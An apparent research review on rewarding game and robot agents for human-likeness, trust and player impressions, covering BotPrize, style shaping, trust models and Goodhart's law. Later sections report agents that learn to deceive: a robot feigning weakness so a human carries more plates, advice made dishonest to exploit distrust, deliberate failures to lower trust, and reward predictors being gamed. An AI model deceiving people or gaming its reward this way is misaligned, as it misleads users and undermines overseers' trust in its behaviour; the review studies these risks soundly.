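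Two bots passed the BotPrize competition's Turing test in 2012, its fifth year. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports humanness ratings of 52.2% for MirrorBot and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2. The next best bot got 36.0%. Human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012).

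The result was very close, although Miikkulainen said at the time that it was "not a fluke". UT^2's rating came from 27 judgments and MirrorBot's from 23, so the percentages correspond to 14 and 12 "human" tags. If each bot had received one fewer, both would have missed the prize. With so few judgments, UT^2's long-run rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

The human average also makes 50% a strange target, since a bot that judges could not tell from a person would have scored about 40%. The players knew the match included bots and were looking for them, which may have made them suspicious of everyone. People in an ordinary game might be less suspicious, especially if nobody has told them they could be facing a bot.

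Neither winning bot learned from the judges' ratings. The UT^2 team evolved neural networks to control the bot's movement in combat, keeping and varying the networks that dealt the most damage, took the least and bumped into walls least often. On its own, this process would have produced perfect aim, which looks inhuman, so the team made the bot's shots less accurate when it was moving fast or its target was far away. The bot also replayed recordings of people's movements to explore the arena or get unstuck, pretended to take part in the judging, and sometimes chased one opponent when that made little sense, as people with a grudge do.

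*MirrorBot* attributes much of that bot's success to imitation. When the bot met a player who didn't seem aggressive, it recorded their aim, movement, jumps and choice of weapon, and played these back as a mirror image. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that it waited about as long as a person takes to react to what they see. A judge who stopped shooting to study the bot would therefore have seen a version of their own behaviour.

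The 2014 contest had a harder scoring system, which averaged judgments from players in the match with judgments from people who watched it. Nobody reached 50%, including the four humans. MirrorBot, unchanged since 2012, came second with 46.7%, behind a human with 49.7%. The two kinds of judgment differed enormously:

| Judged by | Humans, average | Bots, average |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the match | 16.6% | 12.8% |
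| People watching | 68.0% | 63.6% |

A reward based on either rating would therefore depend heavily on where the judge was, and it would also depend on the setting. On one low-gravity map, everyone looked more like a bot because they spent most of their time gliding through the air. Polceanu and colleagues argue that a bot's rating is meaningful only when compared with the ratings people get under the same conditions.

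### Putting human-likeness into the reward

The most direct approach is to reward an agent whenever a judge takes it for a person. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) does this with language models that imitate people writing in chats and on Reddit. When human annotators compared the model's text with the real person's, they picked the model's as human 57% of the time for chats and 50% for Reddit. On Reddit, the model did not clearly beat one rewarded for similarity to the real text. A game agent would need a judge that could assess movement as well as text, and training would require many judgments.

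*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes a program that learns from play data to tell people from bots. The program could serve as a perception predictor, although an agent it classifies as human may not seem human to a person.

Another option is to penalise behaviour that looks unnatural. Researchers have done this for shaking and spinning on the spot, which are common in agents trained only to win. Each penalty covers only a fault that somebody has thought of, but listing what looks wrong may be easier than defining what looks human. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* gives this as part of its case for penalties.

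People can also guide training by judging a bot's behaviour, without writing a formula. NizorBot, the second-best bot in the 2014 BotPrize, had 26 settings in six groups, such as weapon choice and willingness to take risks. An evolutionary program varied the settings and favoured bots that fought well. Periodically, an expert watched a video of the best bot and marked the groups of settings that seemed to produce the most human behaviour. The program then kept those settings fixed and varied the others.

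Some developers train agents with rewards based on what people are thought to want from a game. *Reward Shaping For Video Game Playing Agents Based on Human Motivations* describes nine agents for Pokémon Red, each with a reward modelled on a type of gamer. The "Gardener" earned two gym badges, while the "Ninja" rarely earned any. The project describes its agents as more human-like than earlier ones but reports no ratings by people.

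### Teaching an agent to keep away from walls

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows how a reward for style can come from a person's choices between clips. The agent had to get around two walls to reach a goal. Because its task reward favoured speed, it learned to take the shortest route, scraping along the walls. The researchers wanted it to take a more central path, as a human player might.

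They first tried a penalty for being near a wall. When the penalty was too large, the agent swung too far out. Distance from the walls didn't quite capture the movement they had in mind either, so they had the agent learn the style from comparisons:

1. The agent, already trained to reach the goal, made a set of attempts.
2. The designer saw two short clips at a time and picked the one closer to the desired style, or called them even.
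3. A neural network learned to give higher scores to the kind of movement the designer picked.
4. The agent trained on the task reward plus the network's style score.
5. The agent made new attempts for the designer to compare, and the process began again.

Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, took this approach from the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. In that method, the network scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If S_A and S_B are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the designer picks clip A is

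1 / (1 + e^(S_B − S_A))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the predicted probability that the designer chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the designer's choices. Fifty comparisons were enough for this simple task.

At first, when the combined reward put too much weight on style, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls and stayed there. The team addressed this with potential-based reward shaping, which gives the agent the style score of its new position minus the score of its previous one, so standing still earns no style reward. On a path through positions that score 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the agent receives 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1, the last score minus the first.

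But a path along the wall that scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 also earns 0.1. If early and late rewards count equally, the style reward does not favor the central path, and scraping along the wall is still the best policy. Microsoft Research presents the technique as useful because it leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged, but the aim here was to change how the agent moved.

The team still saw more of the desired style, perhaps because training stopped before the agent had gone back to the fastest route. Discounting could also have helped. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, subtracting the full previous score leaves about 1% of the original style reward.

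The team also replaced the fixed weight on style with one that adjusts itself. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task reward, T_min, and the weight follows from the current task reward, T:

w = w_max × (T − T_min) / (T_start − T_min)

If the agent starts at 150 and the minimum is 110, the style reward has its full weight at the start, half at 130 and none at 110. In the experiments, a lower minimum led to paths farther from the walls. A minimum is easier to use than an arbitrary weight, because a designer can ask for the most reckless driving that still finishes a race in 30 seconds.

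The researchers themselves acted as the designer, and no players judged whether the agent looked human. They also measured style by the average distance from the nearest wall, although they had found this too crude to describe what they wanted. The work therefore shows that an agent can learn roughly what one designer prefers, but players might have other ideas about what looks human.

### Limiting an agent to human movements

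Recent work often restricts the agent's actions rather than changing its reward. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used recordings of people controlling a simulated robot hand in tasks such as opening a door or hammering a nail, with 25 recordings per task. They cut most of the recordings into short sequences of movements, and a neural network learned a limited set of typical sequences. The agent then learned which of these to use next, with a reward that depended only on the task. When people tried to tell the agents from the human recordings, they easily spotted the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but struggled to spot the restricted ones.

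In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) added a second, finer set of movements. Their best agent won 43% of comparisons in a Turing test with 22 evaluators. It looked more human than the same learning algorithm without the restriction but succeeded less often, at 61% of attempts compared with 68%.

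Neither team tested its method in a game. Copying short movements might stop a game character from jerking about, but it would not necessarily give the character a human-like strategy.

### Are generous agents more believable?

In *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents*, Daylamani-Zad and Angelides (2021) trained agents to share in ways economists had observed in people. They used a modified dictator game, in which one player divides tokens between the two players and the other has no say. A token can be worth more to one player than to the other.

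The selfish agent's reward was d, the share of the tokens it kept. An equal-sharing agent had the reward

1 − |d × h − (1 − d) × g|

where h is the value of a token it keeps and g the value of one it gives away. If h = 3 and g = 1, keeping a quarter of the tokens gives both players the same payoff and earns a reward of 1. Keeping half earns 0. A third agent learned to give everything away when tokens were worth more to the other player, and to keep everything when they were worth less.

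Thirty students then played Shield Raid, a game in which the player and an agent charge at gun turrets and the agent decides how much shield energy to share. On a five-point believability scale, the equal-sharing agent averaged 4.50, the third agent 4.19 and the selfish agent 3.84, although selfishness had been the most common behaviour in the economists' experiment. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides concluded that believability depends on how players think people behave, which may differ from how people actually behave.

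This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The questionnaire asked about traits such as awareness, predictability and being social. An agent that shares will seem more social, whether or not it seems more human. People have less reason to be selfish in Shield Raid, because both players win if either reaches the tower. Nobody measured how people would share the energy in that game, so the players' expectations may have been right. Players may also have rated the generous agents highly because they liked them, as people did in Coins.

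### Do believable opponents make a game more engaging?

In the master's thesis *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (Delft University of Technology), van Ham (2025) measured both meanings of human-likeness in the same game. Players recruited soldiers, captured gold mines and tried to destroy the opponent's tower. Each person played three games against one type of opponent, either a scripted bot or one of two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Twenty-seven people finished all three games.

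Van Ham described each player's style by how much they attacked, managed their defences and resources, and explored. The learned agents, which had not trained on any human data, were much closer in style to the human players, at distances of 0.64 and 0.92, compared with 3.00 for the scripted bot. But the distance did not predict how human an opponent seemed.

Players' other impressions better predicted their human-likeness ratings. Opponents that seemed more intelligent and fairer also seemed more human, and these two impressions together explained about a third of the variation in the ratings. Some players may have found it unfair when an opponent attacked at almost every opportunity. The scripted bot took 91% of its chances to attack enemy units, while people took 78%.

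How intelligent an agent seems depends on more than whether it wins. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, an agent trained only by reinforcement learning won 1.1% of its games against people, yet five of the 15 participants picked it as the most human-like. Only one picked a scripted agent that won 13.3%. Participants said they looked for signs such as whether an agent adapted to their play or picked up health when it was low.

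Van Ham found only a weak link between human-likeness and engagement. Ratings of how human an opponent seemed explained 12.8% of the variation in how engaged players said they were (p = 0.0011). That p-value fits an analysis that treated all 81 ratings as independent, although each player gave three. Players who rate everything highly could therefore have produced part of the link. Engagement did not clearly differ between the three opponents. Van Ham watched some of the games and thought that confusion about the rules, or a dislike of strategy games, did more to put players off.

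## Agents that plan around the player's trust

An agent that models what a player believes can learn to manage the player's impression of it, even if its reward doesn't include how the player perceives it. In one simple game, such a robot pretends that work is harder for it than it is, and a trusting human takes over part of the job. One remedy is to reward the agent for gaining trust, and a method exists to limit how much this reduces task performance. But more trust isn't always better, and recent work mostly tries to match people's trust to what the agent can do. Nearly all of this research concerns robots and advice systems rather than video games, and much of it was done only in simulation.

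### The plate-carrying game

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a game in which a human and a robot set a table in two turns. On each turn, one of them can carry up to two plates. Every plate on the table at the end is worth 1 point to both players. A player who carries u plates in one turn loses θ × u² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human. The robot knows both values of θ, but the human does not know the robot's.

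This robot loses 0.2 points for carrying one plate and 0.8 for carrying two. The second plate earns 1 point and loses an extra 0.6, so it is worth carrying. In general, a second plate is worth carrying when 3θ is less than 1, or θ is below 1/3.

If the robot carries two plates on each turn, the rewards are

Robot: 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4

H: 4

Now suppose the robot brings one plate on the first turn. A trusting human assumes that it would have brought two if that had been worth the effort, and concludes that its θ is above 1/3. The human then carries two plates on the second turn:

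Robot: 3 − 0.2 = 2.8

H: 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2

The robot gains 0.4 points, the human loses 2, and the table is one plate short. Carrying two plates earns the human 2 − 1 = 1 point, the same as watching the robot bring one more, so the trick works only if the players settle on the solution where the human takes over.

The robot's reward gives points for plates and subtracts points for effort, with no term for how the human perceives it. The robot still misleads the human, because a human who thinks it is weak will carry more. An agent may therefore try to change a player's opinion of it even when its reward doesn't include that opinion.

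"Trust" here means only that the human takes the robot's actions at face value, without considering that the robot may have chosen them to create an impression. In most other work on trust, the word means a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain.

### When suspicion helps

A suspicious human knows the robot might be pretending and can work out which robots would gain from it. A robot earns 4 − 8θ by carrying all four plates and 3 − θ by carrying one and leaving two to the human, so the second option is better whenever θ is above 1/7. A robot that carries a single plate could therefore have any θ between 1/7 and 1, although only robots with θ above 1/3 really find carrying two plates not worthwhile.

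The human's conclusion about the robot should depend on which robots they expected to meet. In one version of the game, every θ between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely beforehand. Of the robots that would bring one plate, about 78% are then honest, and the average θ of the whole group is 4/7. That is well above 1/3, so even a suspicious human carries the next two plates. The bluff by the robot with θ = 0.2 works because most robots that bring one plate are honest.

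In another version, low values of θ are much more likely than high ones, so only about 15% of the robots that would bring one plate are honest. Losey and Sadigh put the suspicious human's estimate of θ at 0.22, which is too low to justify taking over, so the robot's best choice is to carry all four plates. A trusting human with the same expectations would rule out every θ below 1/3, estimate θ at 0.43 and carry two plates. Being suspicious gains the human 2 points in this version and none in the other.

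### Trying it on people

Losey and Sadigh tested a cruder form of the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a moving cart with help from a virtual robot. In five trials, the robot always pushed to keep the pole upright. In another five, it began by pushing the wrong way so that the person would take over. People did more of the balancing in these trials (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright less of the time (p < 0.05).

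People also misjudged the robot's goal. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it wanted the pole upright averaged 5.60 for the helpful version and 3.45 for the other, although both had that goal. They felt they understood the two about equally well. It is less clear that this false belief made them work harder, because a robot that tips the pole over also creates more work.

The researchers wrote the robot's behaviour by hand and gave it the goal of getting the person involved as well as keeping the pole up. The study therefore shows that such behaviour can mislead people, but the evidence that a robot will find it by optimizing a task reward comes from calculations and simulations. In one simulation, a robot and a human pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table away, which led the simulated human to believe that the robot put little weight on the goal. Both the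 robot and the simulated human did better on their objectives than with two strategies that always pushed forwards. But when the simulated human did not learn from the robot's actions, the pulling could waste effort.

An agent may also have a reason to hide its abilities even when it shares the player's goal. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied a human and a robot who share one reward, for example for building a tall tower of blocks. A capable robot can reach the big blocks, while a less capable one can reach only the small ones nearby. Showing the human which kind of robot it is takes time, and the human may need several turns to understand and adjust. If the task is short or the human learns slowly, the team can do better when both kinds of robot behave the same way. In studies with 43 people, participants earned more in short interactions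 with robots that hid their abilities, and rated them about as highly as robots that revealed them.

Over longer periods, people adapt. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that merges in front of a human driver. The driver slows down at first, but after a few repetitions may speed up to block the car. Existing methods for influencing people worked in the first few interactions and then lost their effect. The researchers had the robot also predict how each action would change the person's future strategy, which sustained its influence for longer. They tested this over more than 25 interactions, with 11 people in a drone task and 20 in a driving simulator. The plate-carrying trick would presumably also wear off once the human had seen the robot carry two plates, unless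 the robot planned for the human's adaptation.

### A model of trust

To reward an agent for gaining trust, a designer needs an estimate of how much the person trusts it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed keeping two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. Trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and its expected value is

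α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. If α = 100 and β = 50, trust is 0.67. With w_s = 10 and w_f = 20, a success raises trust to 110/160 = 0.69, while a failure lowers it to 100/170 = 0.59. As the totals grow, each new event changes trust less. This matches earlier findings that failures usually affect trust more than successes and that trust stabilizes with experience.

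Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who had rated their trust in four simulated drones after each of 100 trials. Its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. These predictions relied on each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The model fit poorly for some people whose trust swung up and down, and for four who almost always reported very low trust.

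### When low trust is useful to the robot

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) used this trust model in a simulated search of 15 sites. At each site, a robot scans for threats and then advises a human whether to wear heavy protective gear. Wearing it takes extra time, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The researchers compared two assumptions about what people do when they distrust the advice. One is that they ignore it and use their own judgement, and the other is that they do the opposite of what the robot advises.

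If people who don't follow the robot's advice do the opposite, low trust is about as useful to the robot as high trust. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a threat. With the penalties used in the simulation, the team loses about 51 points on average if the human wears the gear and about 12 if not, so the honest advice is to leave it off. A human whose trust is 0.2 follows advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. The team then loses about 43 points on average if the robot's advice is honest and about 20 if it is dishonest. The dishonest advice will probably also turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the human more likely to do the opposite next time.

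The simulated robot learned to do this. Around the midpoint of the trust scale, it slightly preferred to drive trust down, because failures change trust faster than successes. When it assumed that people would ignore advice they distrusted, it gave honest advice, because it had better information than the human and could use it only if the human listened. When the researchers instead assumed that the human had better information, the robot preferred low trust again.

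To correct the dishonesty, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for each recommendation that turned out to be right. The bonus started at about 30 points and fell almost to zero by the last site. With an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.67, it barely changed the average mission score (−801 with it and −798 without). With a starting trust of 0.33, it lowered the score from −768 to −833 and raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

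Those figures are for humans who do the opposite of advice they distrust. When the robot wrongly assumed this about a human who would ignore such advice, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763. I think this is the better argument for the bonus, because a designer will rarely know how a particular person reacts to advice they distrust, and honest advice does less damage when the designer guesses wrong.

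### Limiting what the trust reward can cost

The size of that bonus was a judgement call. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for a trust reward with a guaranteed limit on how much task reward the robot could lose by pursuing it. They used potential-based shaping, as Aytemiz and colleagues did for the agent that kept away from walls. Every state s has a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

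R_t = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.9, a reward one round later counts for 90% as much. If Φ is higher in states where the person has had more good experiences, the agent has a reason to create those experiences.

The limit comes from what happens when these rewards add up. In a game of three rounds, the agent passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. After discounting, its three trust rewards are

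γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)

γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂)

γ³Φ(s₄) − γ²Φ(s₃)

The middle terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁). After N rounds, the total is γᴺ times the final potential, minus the starting potential. The agent's actions can't change the starting potential, so only the final potential can affect its choice of policy.

Let A be the best policy for the task alone, and B the best policy once the agent also receives the trust reward. V(A) and V(B) are their expected task rewards, and F(A) and F(B) are their expected final potentials. Because B is the best policy for the combined reward, it must do at least as well as A on that measure:

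V(B) + γᴺF(B) ≥ V(A) + γᴺF(A)

Moving the terms around gives

V(A) − V(B) ≤ γᴺ × [F(B) − F(A)]

The left side is the task reward the agent loses by switching from A to B. It can't be larger than the agent's gain in discounted final potential. If a designer is willing to lose at most ε points on the task, it is enough to choose Φ so that its highest and lowest possible final values differ by no more than ε/γᴺ.

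The trust model makes such a Φ easy to find. Over N sites, the robot can be right at most N times, so α can grow by at most N × w_s. Guo and colleagues made Φ proportional to α and scaled it so that this maximum growth uses the whole allowance. Each correct recommendation then adds ε/N to the robot's total reward. With 15 sites and an allowance of 30 points, each would add 2 points.

They tried this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with a simulated human who does the opposite of any advice they distrust. At the first site, the robot estimated the danger at 6%, so it should have advised the human to leave the gear off. Without a trust reward, it switched to the opposite advice when trust fell below about a half. It gave honest advice in more situations at ε = 30, and in most situations at ε = 300. Each time, it lost at most ε in task reward.

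The earlier figures may explain why a small allowance changes so little. With 15 sites, and ignoring the effect on later ones, the reward at ε = 30 makes honest advice worthwhile only when trust is above about 0.48. At ε = 300, the threshold falls to about 0.27. But 300 points is a lot to risk, since the total lost over a whole mission in the 2021 simulations was between about 700 and 880 points before discounting.

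The guarantee limits the loss but doesn't ensure any particular gain in trust. In a game that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the trust reward would not change the best policy. The calculation also assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. If people react to advice differently, the loss from the robot's chosen policy may exceed ε.

### What happens when a robot maximises trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that a robot can also harm the task by pursuing trust. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the human can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns these points:

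| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Human steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot cannot observe the human's trust directly, so it keeps an estimate and updates it based on what the human does. It also predicts how each success or failure will change that trust, and plans its moves to earn the most points over the whole task. These predictions are based on the choices and trust ratings of 222 people online. A model in which trust affects people's decisions fitted the data slightly better than one without trust, though it also had more parameters.

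In the experiments with people, the robot never failed, so teams did best when the human did not step in. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored trust and reached first for the glass, where people were most likely to step in. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher, both online with 201 people (p = 0.006) and in person with 20 (p = 0.004). Online, people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. Average trust over the whole task was not clearly different between the two robots, but the trust-aware robot benefited from having enough trust by the time it reached for the glass.

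Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. If the human doesn't intervene, the expected result for the glass is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team needs the human to step in. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for each bottle to 0.3.

The robot that maximised points reached for the can first, to find out how much the human trusted it. If the human let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower the human's trust enough that they would step in when it reached for the glass. If the human stepped in at the can, the robot had no need to lower their trust further.

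A robot that maximised trust did almost the reverse, going for the glass at the start, when trust was lowest and the human was most likely to prevent a damaging failure. If the human didn't step in, an early failure would still lower trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that maximised points averaged −1.36 and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The gap is modest, but it goes against the usual assumption that a trusted robot makes a better teammate.

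### Raising trust or making it accurate

The robot in the plate-carrying game exploits excess trust, while the trust-aware robot with the wine glass sometimes needs less trust. Calibrated trust, which matches what the agent can do, is a more sensible aim than high trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that trust has to be calibrated in the particular conditions people meet, and that a high or low average doesn't show that it is. Much research still relies on a single overall trust rating.

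*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) shows that the average can be misleading. Among its simulated teams, the one with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive team had the lowest trust. Because the people were simulated, these results show that trust and performance can diverge under plausible assumptions, but not how often they do.

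The deliberate failures with the bottles lower the human's trust to a suitable level for the glass, but only by making the robot look clumsy with bottles it can handle well. Chen and colleagues treat trust as a single number, and acknowledge that separate estimates for different abilities might be more accurate. The robot also could not speak. If it could tell the human that it often drops glasses, it could correct their trust in how it handles the glass and still clear the bottles.

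*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping trust good enough for the task. A robot might raise trust that is too low, or reduce it when its abilities are poorly suited to the situation. It might also give the human more control, which lowers the amount of trust the task requires without changing what the human believes.

Some evidence from human participants suggests that adapting to people's trust can improve their decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Each person worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10 after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They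 rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant then gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. These explanations reduced mistaken acceptance and rejection by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 20%. Always showing explanations worked less well. A compulsory ten-second pause also helped people who trusted the assistant too much. An "AI is thinking" message, shown when no extra thinking was happening, did not help people who trusted it too little.

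These rules were fixed, not learned, but the results suggest that a designer could reward an agent for the accuracy of people's final decisions and let it learn when to explain itself. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) moves toward this by using a learning method related to the iCat's to indicate when a person should rely on AI advice. The method earned higher rewards on data from earlier studies of human decision-making.

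An agent would still have to know how much the player trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome in most games. When they tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, they could not reliably identify when it was very high or very low.

An agent rewarded only for a small gap between a player's trust and its own ability could learn to close the gap by performing worse instead of by correcting the player's trust, so it would need a task reward as well. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a system that tracks this gap step by step, one participant began with a trust score of 0.658 in a machine whose estimated trustworthiness was 0.925. The gap soon shrank from 0.267 to 0.072 because the machine got worse, while the participant's trust stayed the same.

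Guo and colleagues describe, but did not simulate, a version of their shaping reward that moves trust towards a chosen target. The designer would have to know the right target, which for advice about gear could be based on how often the robot's warnings prove correct. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions have no such standard, because nobody can say which answer is correct or because the AI changes the goals by which the person would judge it. For example, a teammate's advice on how to win can be right or wrong, but if the teammate also persuades the player to care less about winning, its record of good advice is no longer enough to determine how much the player should trust it.

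## When seeming good and being good come apart

An agent rewarded for the impression it makes can improve that impression by getting better or by only seeming better. There is a good general argument that training will often produce an agent that only seems better, although each step of the argument can fail, and seeming better without being better is more harmful for some qualities than for others. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on human approval. It mostly supports the argument, but one of the best-known experiments had serious faults, and none of the game experiments described so far tested the argument directly.

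### Which impressions can be wrong

Competence is the easiest quality to check, because a researcher can have the agent play a few thousand games and count the wins. Players' impressions of an agent's skill can be quite wrong, as in the Hanabi experiment where people thought SmartBot was the better player although the scores did not clearly differ. Such mistakes can also do harm, because a player who overrates a teammate will leave it jobs it can't do.

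Seeming good and being good differ much less when the goal is enjoyment, because a player who is having fun is not mistaken about that, even if the opponent is losing on purpose. The measurement can still be wrong, for example if software classifies concentration as boredom, and someone can enjoy an evening's play and regret it the next day. But an agent that really makes the game more enjoyable has achieved what the designer wanted.

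Warmth lies somewhere between the two. It is partly conduct, such as how many coins an agent steals in Coins, and partly how the player feels about the treatment, which can't really be false. It is also partly intention. A program may have no goodwill in the ordinary sense, but its policy either takes account of the other player's points or ignores them, which affects what it will do in situations the player hasn't seen yet. The main risk is an agent that acts considerately where players tend to notice and selfishly everywhere else.

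### The argument from Goodhart's law

The general problem is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four could affect an agent rewarded for players' opinions.

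The mildest form is *regressional*. A measure usually equals the quality plus some error, so picking whatever scores highest also favors large positive errors. A team that drafts basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall players who aren't very good. Suppose that players' liking for a move and the predictor's error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. If the predictor rates a move 2 points above average, players' expected liking for it is only 1 point above average, so the agent still gains, but half as much as predicted.

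*Extremal* failures happen when training takes the agent outside the range where the measure worked. People may like an opponent that pauses for a second before a difficult move, but probably not one that pauses for a minute.

In a *causal* failure, the measure and the quality are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both good and long. A predictor may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people preferred Hanabi agents whose actions were more varied, but an agent rewarded for variety might vary its actions for no reason.

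Finally, in an *adversarial* failure, the agent manipulates the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its models to be able to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

For a game-playing agent, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent's reward depends on an impression, or an estimate of one.
2. Some actions improve the impression without improving the quality behind it.
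3. Some of those actions cost the agent less than a real improvement would.
4. Training leads the agent to them.

If all this is true, the agent will come to seem better than it is.

The simplest reply to this argument is that designers don't have to reward agents for the impression they make. McKee and colleagues rewarded their prosocial agents for the other player's points, and players came to see the agents as warm. The argument largely doesn't apply to such agents, but it still applies to those rewarded based on ratings, facial expressions or a perception predictor.

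A better objection is that repeated play exposes pretence, but this only helps if the discovery affects the reward. Someone who plays fifty games with a partner will find out whether its hints are good, and drivers who met the same pushy self-driving car a few times began to block it. But if players rate the agent after a single match, or meet a different opponent every time, it earns the good rating before they find out. Some pretence also looks exactly like honest play. The children who captured the iCat's queen thought it had made a mistake, and more games of the same kind might not have changed their minds.

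Seeming better isn't always easier than being better. An agent in Coins can make a good impression by leaving some coins alone, which is easy and makes the impression accurate. An agent is more likely to seem better without being better when further improvement gets hard. A strong agent may need many more training games to win another 1% of the time, while a friendly gesture takes no effort.

During training, the agent may also never try the actions that would mislead people, especially if it can do little besides discard cards. Even if it does, the damage depends on how the predictor's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in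 quality, the effect is strong, and among the highest-scoring options a higher score goes with lower quality. A perception predictor that makes many small errors is therefore less dangerous than one that is usually accurate but occasionally gives scores that are far too high.

Even when all four steps hold, making a good impression is sometimes the only goal. A designer who wants children to enjoy chess succeeds even if they enjoy it for a silly reason, though whether they would consent to the method is a separate question. The argument is strongest for competence, where players can be wrong about something that matters to them.

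### Fooling the player or fooling the predictor

An agent can benefit when a player misjudges it or when the perception predictor incorrectly predicts how the player perceives it.

The two-move example from earlier shows what happens when the predictor is wrong. Move A wins more often, and players like move B more. Now add move C, which the predictor greatly overrates. The weight on liking is again 0.2:

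| Move | Chance of winning | Predicted liking | True liking | Total with predicted liking | Total with true liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The agent picks C, although players like it much less than B and it is the worst of the three by the designer's standard. But during training, the only visible change is that the average reward goes up.

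Move C deceives nobody, since any player who saw it would give it a low rating. Suppose instead that the number is a rating of competence, and that players do rate C at 1.0 because it looks brilliant, although its actual quality is 0.3. The predictor then gets the players' ratings right, so collecting more of them would only confirm its estimate. To find the problem, someone has to measure how good the move is.

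The first kind of failure has already occurred in a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned from a predictor fitted to choices between clips one or two seconds long. In one test, all the choices came from the start of training, when the agent still played badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, so the same rally could go on forever. A program that knew the true score had made the choices without error, but the predictor still learned only part of what earns points.

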